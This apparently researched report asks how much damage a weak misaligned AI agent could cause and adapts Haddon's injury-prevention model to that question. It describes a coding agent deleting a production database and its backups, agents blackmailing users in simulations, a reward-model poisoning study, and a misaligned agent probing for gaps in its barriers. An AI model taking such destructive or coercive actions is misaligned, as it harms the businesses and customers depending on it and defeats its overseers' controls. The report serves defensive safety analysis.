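# How Much Harm a Weak but Misaligned AI Agent Can Do

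## What a weak misaligned agent is and what is in question

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing about misaligned AI concerns highly capable systems that might out-plan the people trying to stop them. A less familiar question is how much harm a misaligned agent of modest ability could do, and whether its lack of skill is enough to make it safe. Two incidents, seven years apart, suggest opposite answers.

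In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a text-writing model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a cheerful way. People compared sample continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and GPT-2 then learned to write what the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from natural English. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the ideal outcome of such training as

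$$\pi(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the passage, $y$ is a continuation, $\rho$ is its probability under the original model, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Continuations that are plausible and well rated become more likely.

Then a rewrite of the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would ordinarily produce incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still favoured natural English while rewarding the lowest-rated text. In the formula, the exponent becomes $-r/\beta$. The raters' instructions told them to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep and found out when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "maximally bad output".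 It also suggests that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, would have let a rater stop the run, so presumably some raters had to read the explicit text. Beyond that and a spoiled training run, neither account mentions any harm. The model had no tools and could only write text.

In the other incident, in April 2026, a coding agent with no known bad aim took nine seconds to delete the whole production database of PocketOS, a rental-management company, along with the backups. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PC Gamer reported that the incident ended well thanks to the company's cloud provider.

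### Tools, aims and access

In this field, a tool is a function that a model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that a language model can draft a letter or recommend a share, while an agent with the right tools can send an email or place a trade, often with little human oversight.

A system's "aim" here means whatever training has shaped it to bring about, whether or not it has an inner life. A misaligned system is like a call-centre worker who gets a bonus for short calls and hangs up on difficult customers. The worker is doing what the bonus scheme rewards, which isn't what the employer wanted.

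Two further terms describe an agent's access. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the agent's environment that lets it affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. A house-sitter may have permission to use a key only to water the plants, but the key also opens the study. Software has the same gap between access and permission, and it is easier to miss. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login details, or through a tool that runs code and has the right access tokens. Someone who gives an agent a logged-in browser to book train tickets has therefore also given it access to the Drive, probably without deciding to.

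Leverage is the size of a loss relative to the effort and skill needed for the action that caused it. For example, leaving a bath tap running takes no skill but can bring down the ceiling of the flat below. Leverage has no agreed unit, so comparisons between cases are rough.

### Misuse, mistake and misalignment

In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the agent to cause it. Stein cites criminals who manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. A mistake is harm that nobody wants. For example, agents in commercial use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Misalignment covers harm caused by the system's own aims, even if everyone who built and deployed it meant well. Stein's example is agents that blackmailed their users in simulations.

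Among these examples, the real losses all come from misuse and mistakes. Any estimate of what a misaligned agent could do has to rely on those records, which is reasonable up to a point. An agent that can wipe a database by mistake could also do it deliberately, because the command has the same effect either way. The accident records are less useful for estimating how often an agent would seek out such a command.

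Mistakes and misalignment are also harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a post on the blog Thing of Things, argues that many failures that look like lack of ability come from wrong aims. Its main example is a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim, or it may have learned to shoot people in hats because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did, and the child was wearing a hat. By the same reasoning, a coding agent that deletes important files was able to leave them alone, but training had rewarded it for passing tests and not for doing what the user wanted.

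A reader of the essay objected that this makes "misalignment" too broad. If every departure from ideal behaviour counts, then so does ordinary buggy software, and the term no longer identifies the new risk it was useful for describing, a machine that behaves as if it were hostile. The objection seems right about some of the examples, since a deleted file does not show which kind of failure caused the deletion. But it does not undermine the drone comparison. A drone with the wrong target kills people reliably and does more harm as its aim improves, while one that cannot aim kills people by chance.

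OpenAI's reversed reward was a case of both human error and misalignment, because a mistake in the code produced a misaligned model. A reversal of that kind can also happen without a bug. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports fine-tuning a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single subject area, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as the better one. The model's preferences also inverted in seven other areas that the data did not cover. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. A thousand examples is a very small dataset, and reward models help train most current language models.

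### What "weak" means in late 2026

A weak agent is one well below the best current systems in planning, deception and technical skill. This definition is relative, so the threshold rises as the best systems improve.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are the best-measured stand-in for cheap, widely available AI. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, found that between January and May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or six on a stricter count. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap in hacking skill of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at 6 to 7 months.

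These figures probably understate the open models' lag somewhat. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot tune their models to. Epoch AI adds that the leading laboratories do not always release their most capable systems, which hides part of the gap. Six months to a year seems a fair estimate.

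The price gap is wider than the skill gap. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, would cost $0.28 at list prices. Some capable models can also run without a data centre. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best systems of 6 to 12 months earlier on benchmarks, though the lag is likely somewhat longer in real use.

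A leading open model, though, is arguably behind the frontier rather than weak. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of a family that OpenAI released in March 2026, is a better example of a weak model. It scores 146 on Epoch AI's index, against 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, released a month later. But o1, from December 2024, scores 143, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scores 142. The margins of error overlap, so it is safe to say only that a model near the bottom of the 2026 range is at least about as capable as models near the top in early 2025.

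It is harder to say what those points mean in practice. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing group METR, reports the length of software task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 152 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. By spring 2026, then, an agent that anyone could download could probably complete a fair share of two-hour tasks, though this is a rough inference because the index and METR's tasks are different tests. The best models of early 2025 scored about eight points lower, which is also the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

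Open models also appear to have become more useful commercially. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that nobody used R1, the celebrated open model of January 2025, for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models of 2026, can do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. Willison reported that by autumn Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 and roughly matched it on its maker's own tests, and that the maker had promised to release the weights by 4 November.

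The strongest agents now exceed what METR can reliably measure, and since May 2026 it has warned that its tasks are not reliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. An agent that can handle two-hour jobs is weak by that standard, but it would have led the field in early 2025. None of these measurements covers deception, the part of the definition with the least evidence here. An inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried, may hold for one year's weak model but not for the next year's.

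### The intuition and its rival

This report tests the view that an AI agent's bad aims are harmless if its capability is low. Thing of Things reports people saying, roughly, that they aren't worried about AI risk because AIs are really bad at things.

There are good reasons to think that weakness limits the harm an agent can do. Most of the disasters people imagine take many steps. The agent has to form a plan, hide it from people who would stop it, and carry on after setbacks, all of which takes skill. Errors also compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 20-step plan about 36% of the time and a 50-step plan about 8% of the time. Real agents' failures cluster by task instead of falling evenly on every step. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another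 third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Still, METR's method depends on the fact that success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and agents do even worse when the task is messy.

An agent with a 95% chance of succeeding at each step also has a 95% chance of completing a one-step plan. The intuition therefore depends on the assumption that serious harm takes a long plan.

The rival idea is that harm depends on skill, access and surroundings together. Stein comes close to saying this. In Stein's account, the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misaligned behaviour, and the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harmful action. Stein also distinguishes how complex a goal an agent can pursue, which depends largely on the model, from how many steps it takes without asking anyone, which depends on how it was configured.

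A little notation makes the disagreement exact. Let $R$ be the set of actions within an agent's reach, $s(a)$ the skill that action $a$ requires, and $L(a)$ the loss that follows from it in that particular setting. The worst that an agent of skill $k$ can do in a single action is then

$$\max\{\,L(a) : a \in R,\; s(a) \le k\,\}$$

Both sides agree that this can only grow as $k$ grows. The intuition adds the claim that $L(a)$ is small wherever $s(a)$ is small. This claim held for GPT-2 in 2019 because $R$ contained only writing text. It failed at PocketOS because sending a deletion command takes almost no skill, so it made no difference that the agent there ran on one of the strongest models of its day. The sketch leaves out repeated attempts and many agents acting at once, both of which could make the total larger.

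*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes a related argument about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that writers of AI catastrophe scenarios give the AI enormous ability because they assume its human opponents are reasonably competent. If the humans are less competent, the AI needs less ability. The AIs Kendiukhov imagines are slightly above human level in the fields that matter, so they are not weak agents. The supporting evidence is a series of anecdotes chosen for their folly, including OpenAI's reversed reward, which establish that such failures happen but not how common they are. One commenter on the essay thought that much of the split between optimists and pessimists about AI might come from how competent they expect organisations to be. The same is probably true of disagreement about weak agents. Someone who pictures a company with tested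 backups and a second person approving every deletion will find it obvious that a weak agent can do little harm, but someone who has worked at a company without those safeguards may not.

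## How injury research explains harm: energy, release and barriers

In the middle of the twentieth century, public health researchers had a similar disagreement about car crashes, falls and burns. Most studied the people who had accidents and looked for what those people had done wrong. A few thought it would be more useful to study the car, the road or the machine. Their theory explains how a trivial act can cause a large loss, which is the only way a weak AI agent is likely to cause one.

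### Energy as the cause of injury

Two Americans contributed most to the theory: the psychologist James Gibson and the physician William Haddon, who in 1966 became the first head of the federal road-safety agency. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980) traces it back to John Gordon, who noticed in 1949 that injuries, like infectious diseases, occur in local outbreaks, vary with the seasons, and are more common in some places and social classes than others. Gordon looked for the equivalent of a germ in accidents and proposed things like a loose board or a glass-panelled door.

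Haddon thought it was a mistake to call a loose board the agent of a broken leg, because many people break a leg without one. In epidemiology, an agent is something that must be present for a particular kind of damage to happen, as the malaria parasite must be for malaria.

Gibson gave a better answer in 1961: "Injuries to a living organism can be produced only by some energy interchange." The energy may be mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon reached essentially the same conclusion three months later. He said he had not read or heard Gibson's paper, though he had attended part of the conference Gibson wrote it for. Haddon added that some injuries come from interference with the body's own energy exchange, as in drowning or carbon monoxide poisoning, and that frostbite comes from a lack of heat. He called a missing necessity of this kind a "negative agent".

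In injury research, the "agent" is the energy, not the person who releases it, and the term is unrelated to the "agent" in "AI agent". The energy usually arrives through a carrier, which may be an object, such as a hot rivet or a power line, or a biting animal. Haddon complained that researchers kept confusing the carrier with the energy, which he compared to confusing the mosquito with the malaria parasite.

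Energy does not always injure. The damage comes, as Runyan and Baker (2009), in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, explain, when it reaches the body in quantities or at rates that the body cannot withstand. A car shows how both matter. The energy of a moving object is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

where $m$ is its mass and $v$ its speed. A 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, carries about 145 kilojoules. At 100 km/h it carries about 579 kilojoules, four times as much, because the energy grows with the square of the speed.

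Now suppose the driver glances at a phone and nudges the wheel. Pushing the rim 10 centimetres with a force of 5 newtons, roughly the weight of a half-litre bottle of water, takes half a joule. At 50 km/h, the car has about 290,000 times that much kinetic energy, and at 100 km/h more than a million times. The engine had already given the car this energy, and the driver's slip only changed where it went.

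The rate at which energy is released matters, because half a digestive biscuit also contains about 145 kilojoules of food energy. John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, once stopped from 632 mph in 1.4 seconds while properly strapped in, and *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) reports that he suffered no permanent injury. His body gave up about 400 times as much energy as it would have in a crash at 50 km/h. But his average deceleration was about 21 times the force of gravity, compared with about 28 for a person who stops from 50 km/h in a twentieth of a second. Hugh De Haven, an early crash researcher, had already studied people who survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Haddon credits De Haven's work with showing that most people who died in cars would have lived if the cars had packaged them better.

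On the road, then, an easy action can have a large effect. A nudge of the steering wheel that does nothing in a parked car can kill someone at 100 km/h.

### From careless people to dangerous surroundings

Baker and Haddon wanted to put money into whatever reduced deaths and injuries most, wherever in the sequence of events it acted. Drivers do cause crashes, and Baker and Haddon cite studies in which between half and three-quarters of the drivers who died in crashes they had apparently caused had been drinking. But they did not conclude that safety work should concentrate on drivers' behaviour, because the biggest cause of a crash is not necessarily the best place to intervene.

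Haddon compared the problem to polio. Before there was a vaccine, one way to keep children away from the virus was to close swimming pools. Vaccination acts later, after a child is exposed to the virus, and does not require children to change their daily behavior.

Blame can also hide a cause that somebody could fix. If a driver pulls out at a junction and hits a car coming from the right, people tend to call it the driver's fault, even if a building blocked the view. Pedestrian deaths in Baltimore and Rio de Janeiro suggest how much the surroundings can matter. Most of the pedestrians who died in Baltimore were very young, elderly or drunk, while most in Rio were sober adults of working age. Baker and Haddon put the death rate for that group at about 20 times the rate for the same group in Baltimore, and attributed the difference partly to Rio's more dangerous traffic. The cities differ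 in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Haddon went further and accused carmakers of spending "many unnecessarily bloody years" blaming drivers to avoid building safer cars. He ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety while carmakers and the US government fought over compulsory crash protection, and he openly wanted the carmakers to lose.

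The results seem to favour Haddon's side, though it is unclear by how much. Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* estimates that federal vehicle standards based on his approach saved 328,551 American lives between 1960 and 2002. That count starts six years before Haddon took over the road-safety agency and set up the first federal standards, so he can't take credit for all of it. It is also impossible to know exactly how many people would have died without the standards.

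### Ten strategies and a matrix

Haddon began sorting the ways to prevent damage in 1962, and in 1970 he published the result in a short article called "On the Escape of Tigers". That article was about energy, from hurricanes to the cuts and bruises of daily life. By 1980 he had widened the list to cover every kind of hazard in the environment, including microbes and oil spills. In Haddon's later version, with one of his own examples for each, the strategies are:

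1. Prevent the hazard from coming into existence, for example by not producing plutonium.
2. Reduce the amount of it, as with the lead in paint.
3. Prevent its release. Miners bolt or prop up the roof of a mine.
4. Slow the release or change where it goes, as a car's brakes do.
5. Separate the hazard from what it could damage, in time or space, for example with a walkway over it.
6. Put a material barrier between the two, such as a surgeon's gloves.
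7. Change the basic qualities of the hazard. A roadside pole can break away when a car hits it.
8. Make people or things more resistant, as immunisation does.
9. Begin to counter the damage already done, for example by rescuing people from a shipwreck.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate, as when a town rebuilds after an earthquake.

The list covers strategies from before the hazard exists to long after the damage. Runyan and Baker particularly value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a hazard they take for granted has to exist. Their examples include certain handguns and toys with lead paint.

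Often the work requires the hazard. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* (2023) points out that the energy that injures a building worker may be the same energy that does the job. A crane is only useful if it can lift loads heavy enough to injure someone, so the builders have to keep that energy and control its release.

Haddon also devised a grid, now known as the Haddon matrix. Its rows are the periods before, during and after the event. Its columns are the person, the carrier of the energy, and the surroundings. Haddon filled it in for a factory machine that could catch a worker's hand:

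| | Person | Carrier (the machine) | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | Make workers better at avoiding injury | Shield the moving parts | Supervise the work better |
| **During** | Do not hire workers who are unusually easy to injure | Have the machine stop and sound an alarm if it catches someone | Give other people an alarm to set off |
| **After** | Teach workers what to do when injured | Fit a release for a hand that is still trapped | Provide emergency care and rehabilitation |

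The matrix makes gaps easy to see. A factory that has only told its workers to take care has filled in the top left cell and left the other eight empty. Some versions have more columns. SafetyLit divides the surroundings into physical and social, so the condition of the road and attitudes to drink-driving go in separate columns.

Neither the list nor the matrix determines which measure to choose. Haddon called them aids to thinking and warned that they give no formula for a particular case.

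### Passive and active protection

In the early 1960s Haddon also began to classify safety measures by how much the people they protect have to do. Active protection works only if those people act, usually repeatedly, while passive protection works without their help. Baker and Haddon give the example of drinking water. A city can purify the supply, which is passive protection, or tell every household to boil its own water, which is active. Many measures fall between the two.

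American attempts in the early 1970s to get people to wear seat belts show how hard active protection can be. In one experiment, in a town with two separate television cables, viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to wear belts, but belt use did not rise. A national campaign of the same kind would have cost about seven million dollars. The warning light and buzzer that carmakers added to 1972 models made no substantial difference because most people found ways around them. Many 1974 models would not start until the people in front had completed a sequence that involved handling their belts. According to Baker and Haddon, early results showed about half of the drivers of those cars wearing belts, compared with a quarter in cars without this feature.

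An airbag works without any action by the driver. Belt use has risen a great deal in the half century since those figures, with the help of laws and fines, so active protection can work. But the increase took decades of enforcement, and each driver still has to fasten the belt on every trip.

Passive protection still takes effort, but it moves the work from millions of drivers to a few manufacturers and officials, which is partly why the carmakers fought it. Haddon cites electricity as a hazard that society already handles this way. Insulation, fuses, circuit breakers and high wires prevent most electrical injuries without relying much on people to be careful around live current.

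### Applying the model to AI agents

Haddon died in 1985, and searches found no published work that applies his model to AI agents, so the analogy is this report's own and has no backing from injury researchers. But Haddon took some of the steps the analogy needs when he extended his strategies to hazards other than energy and to people who mean harm, including "regimes that may, or do, wage war". One of the four case studies in his 1973 paper, *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, is about how to reduce the damage that a mob could do to the White House. *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies* (2019) applied the matrix to terrorist bombings on underground trains.

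Three terms carry the model over. A stored hazard is the loss that a setting could release if something set it off, whoever or whatever does so. A triggering action is an act that releases a stored hazard and takes little effort compared with the loss. A barrier is anything that prevents a release, keeps it from what it could damage, or limits the damage. For an agent that deletes a company's database, the comparison with a car crash looks like this:

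| In the model | Car crash | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Stored hazard | The energy of the moving car | The loss the company would suffer without its data |
| Triggering action | A nudge of the wheel | A deletion command |
| Carrier | The car | The account and tools that carry out the command |
| What needs protection | People's bodies | The company and its customers |
| Tolerance | The deceleration a body can bear | The time the business can run without its data |
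| Barriers | A guardrail, an airbag | A limit on the agent's permissions, a backup it cannot reach |

The AI agent corresponds to the driver in a car crash. The driver's strength is a poor measure of the damage because the driver sets off the crash but supplies hardly any of the energy. The agent also supplies hardly any of the energy, so its ability can be a poor guide to the harm it might do.

In the PocketOS deletion, the stored hazard was the company's dependence on its database. The harm came from the lack of something the business needed, as frostbite comes from a lack of heat. The backups should have been a barrier, but the agent deleted them too, so in Haddon's terms the company had not separated them from the hazard.

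All ten strategies have counterparts for a company like this. It can avoid collecting data it doesn't need and discard old records, so there is less to lose. It can withhold permission to delete data, or slow the release by keeping deleted data for a week before destroying it. The agent can work on a copy, with the backups in an account it cannot open. A checking program can sit between the agent and the live database. Encryption changes the quality of the hazard, because a leaked file that nobody can read does little damage. A business that can run on paper for a day is more resistant to an outage. If the agent still causes damage, the company can cut off its access and then restore the data.

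The distinction between active and passive protection also applies to AI agents. A box that asks the user to confirm each deletion is active, because somebody has to read it every time, and experience with the seat-belt buzzer suggests that many users won't. A login without permission to delete anything is passive. An instruction telling the agent not to delete files is weaker than either, because it depends on the agent whose reliability is in doubt.

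Passive barriers can also work without anyone knowing why the accident began. Haddon pointed out that pasteurisation makes milk safer even if nobody knows which germs were in it. Baker and Haddon noted that airbags and good guardrails save lives whether the crash began with an icy road, failed brakes or a suicidal driver. Similarly, a backup that an AI agent cannot reach helps whether the agent deleted a file through incompetence or in pursuit of a bad goal.

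Like a crash, an AI agent can also do its damage quickly. A crash does its damage in less than a tenth of a second, and Haddon suspected that people would have understood crashes long ago if they happened as slowly as smallpox. His institute made slow-motion films of them, and first-time viewers often said they had never understood what happened in a crash. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, which is longer but still leaves little time for a person to notice and step in, so barriers against such an event have to be in place beforehand. Afterwards, people can use a detailed log of the agent's commands to study what happened, as they did with the slow-motion films.

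For AI agents, the "person" column of the matrix needs to be split into two, one for the agent and one for the people at risk. In Haddon's factory, the worker who makes the mistake may be the one who loses a hand, so workers have a strong reason to take care. An AI agent that wipes a database suffers no injury, and the people it harms may be customers who have never heard of it.

### Where the analogy breaks

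Energy is conserved, so a car whose motion carries 145 kilojoules cannot deliver more than that from its motion. If the fuel tank catches fire it can release far more, but an engineer can calculate that amount too. Data and authority have no comparable limit. Someone who copies a file of patient records leaves the original in place and can easily make more copies. An administrator's password works as well on the thousandth use as on the first, and it may let its holder create new accounts with powers of their own. This makes it harder to tell whether anyone has reduced the amount of the hazard, because deleting one copy of a sensitive file does little good if three others remain.

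Copying helps the defender as well. A company can back up its entire database and may be able to undo most of a deletion, whereas a driver's body can't be backed up. The comparison with a crash therefore probably makes deletions look worse than they are, and leaks less bad than they are, since the extra copies are what make a leak harmful.

Leaks also tend to do their damage more slowly. Haddon proposed defining an injury as damage that appears within 48 hours, mainly to distinguish it from disease, though he saw no good reason to give slower harms less attention. The PocketOS outage would fit his definition. Someone whose medical history is exposed might lose a job because of it five years later, a delay more like that of disease caused by asbestos.

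Harm from AI agents also lacks a common unit. Injury researchers can compare a fall with a crash in joules, but there is no agreed way to say how many hours of outage are as bad as one leaked medical record. This problem is smaller than it looks, because joules measure the hazard rather than the harm. Half a biscuit contains about as much energy as a car moving at 50 km/h. Haddon's own matrix has an extra row for results, which lists damage to people, equipment and surroundings separately before any total is made.

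Injury researchers have a good idea of how much the human body can bear. De Haven and Stapp could learn something about everyone's tolerance from a few falls and rocket-sled rides because human bodies are fairly alike. Organizations differ more, so a company's estimate of how long it could manage without its records may be useless to a hospital.

Software barriers are also less stable than physical ones. *Preventing fatal accidents in construction through the management of barriers* notes that classic barrier theory relies on the laws of physics. An engineer can calculate what force a guardrail will withstand and expect the answer to hold next month. A software permission is a setting that somebody can change in a second, and an agent with enough access can change it itself. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objects more broadly to models of this kind, arguing that accidents can arise from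 the way parts interact even when no part has failed.

The most serious difference is that a misaligned agent may look for the release, while a physical hazard such as a falling rock does not. If one of a building's fifty doors is unlocked, the wind probably won't open it, but a burglar who tries every handle will. Accident records mostly show how often people came upon a gap by chance, so they may make a set of barriers look stronger than it would be against an agent searching for the gap.

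Haddon's strategies still apply to such an agent, as his example of a mob at the White House suggests, but the list doesn't cover how well each kind of barrier holds up against something that adapts. The airbag that protects a suicidal driver shows that a barrier can work even when the person who causes the crash has bad intentions, as long as that person can't control the barrier. Most of the 1972 drivers found a way around the buzzer, even though they meant no harm.

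A weak agent resembles the falling rock more than a strong agent does, because it is worse at planning a search and at recognising what it finds. Accident records may be a fair guide for a very weak agent. But trying door handles takes little skill, and a program can try a great many with little computing power, so weakness gives less protection when the agent can keep trying.

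## Step one: sizing the harm the surroundings could release

The first step in judging a weak agent is to estimate how much harm its surroundings make possible, without considering the agent itself. An agent that works on a throwaway copy of a database can't destroy the real one by deleting things, however clever it is. The agent at PocketOS had access to the real database and its backups, and deleted them in nine seconds.

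In the notation used earlier, $L(a)$ is the loss that follows from action $a$. If $L_{\max}$ is the most that the setting could lose, then

$$L(a) \le L_{\max} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

and this holds at every level of skill. Skill affects how much of $L_{\max}$ an agent can release, but the setting determines how much there is. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, make a similar point about the AI of their day, whose harm they call "limited to power that we put directly in their control". The limit is less firm for a strong agent, which might break into a neighbouring system and so add a second stored hazard to the first. It is a better guide for a weak one, as long as the assessor counts everything that the agent's logins open.

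Starting here is also practical, because an estimate of what a company could lose stays useful for longer than an estimate of its agent's skill. The company may change the model behind the agent several times a year and would need to reassess the agent's skill each time, but its payroll and customer records change much more slowly.

Three well-documented accidents show how much harm a small software fault can release. None involved an AI agent or a misaligned goal, and the programs at fault had essentially no intelligence.

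### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight neither admitted nor denied. The router still contained code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting elsewhere, so the old code would never stop if anything switched it on. Knight didn't retest the old code after the change.

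Seven years later Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to begin on 1 August 2012. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old feature. Knight installed the code over several days, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent out orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute and over $2 million per customer order.

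The stored hazard was Knight's ability to commit its own money at machine speed, with no enforced limit on the total. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order, and the positions grew to more than 3,000 times that size. Anyone who relied on the limit to size the hazard would have badly underestimated it, so an assessor should count a limit only if something enforces it.

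Knight's staff had chances to prevent the loss or cut it short. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old feature and reported an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff saw the positions growing at the opening, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not show the limits and fell behind under the volume of trades. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, but this made it worse because incoming orders set off the old code on those as well. The trading ended when Knight stopped sending orders, though it had no set procedure for doing so when the router malfunctioned.

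The delay was expensive because the positions kept growing. Stopping after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $50 million if it had grown evenly, but it probably didn't, since Knight's own trades moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

Knight had also had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking what else might send mistaken orders. When the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, Daniel Hawke, one of its enforcement officials, advised brokers to ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm, and the same questions work for an AI agent.

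### The CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. This lets it watch the whole machine, but also means that a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small updates that describe new signs of attack. These updates contain settings, not program code.

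CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the accident to a list that was one item short. The definition of a feature introduced in February 2024 specified 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every update accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never read it. An update on 19 July required a particular value, which made Falcon read past the end of the list and crash Windows.

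CrowdStrike had tested the feature in several ways, but all 12 of its automated test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, as did the first updates sent to customers, which had worked. A separate program that checks updates before release approved the faulty file because it was written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 inputs. The number of checks was a poor guide to how much protection they gave, because none of them tested the case that would fail.

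According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the update went out at 04:09 UTC and the company withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the damage was broad because CrowdStrike's customers are large organisations that run many critical services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly shut.

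The best measurements of the damage come from American hospitals. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) used their existing system for detecting ransomware attacks, which scanned hospital networks from outside. It detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with data. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Among the services whose recovery the researchers timed, most came back within six hours, but about 8% stayed down for more than two days. Scanning networks from outside can't show whether a hospital had a workaround or whether any patient was harmed.

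This accident cost at least $2 billion in the UK alone, according to an estimate in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The paper uses this accident and Knight's to argue against a claim that an AI would need great stealth to do severe harm.

Withdrawing the update after 78 minutes stopped it from reaching more machines but did not repair those that already had it. At first, a person had to repair each computer directly. CrowdStrike introduced automated methods on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

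CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could stay a version or two behind. The small updates had neither safeguard. Since the accident, CrowdStrike has sent them to larger and larger groups of machines, pausing to check for problems before each step. If the faulty update had gone first to one machine in a hundred, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

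But staging helps only if the fault shows up in the early group. Knight also installed its new code in stages, and learned nothing from doing so because the old code did not run until 1 August.

### The North American blackout, 14 August 2003

In August 2003, a power cut struck an area of the north-eastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) gives estimates of the U.S. cost from $4 billion to $10 billion. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

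Demand that day was not unusual for August, and operators had handled higher demand before, so high demand alone does not explain the blackout. At 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures. About an hour later, the failure of a single line set off the blackout.

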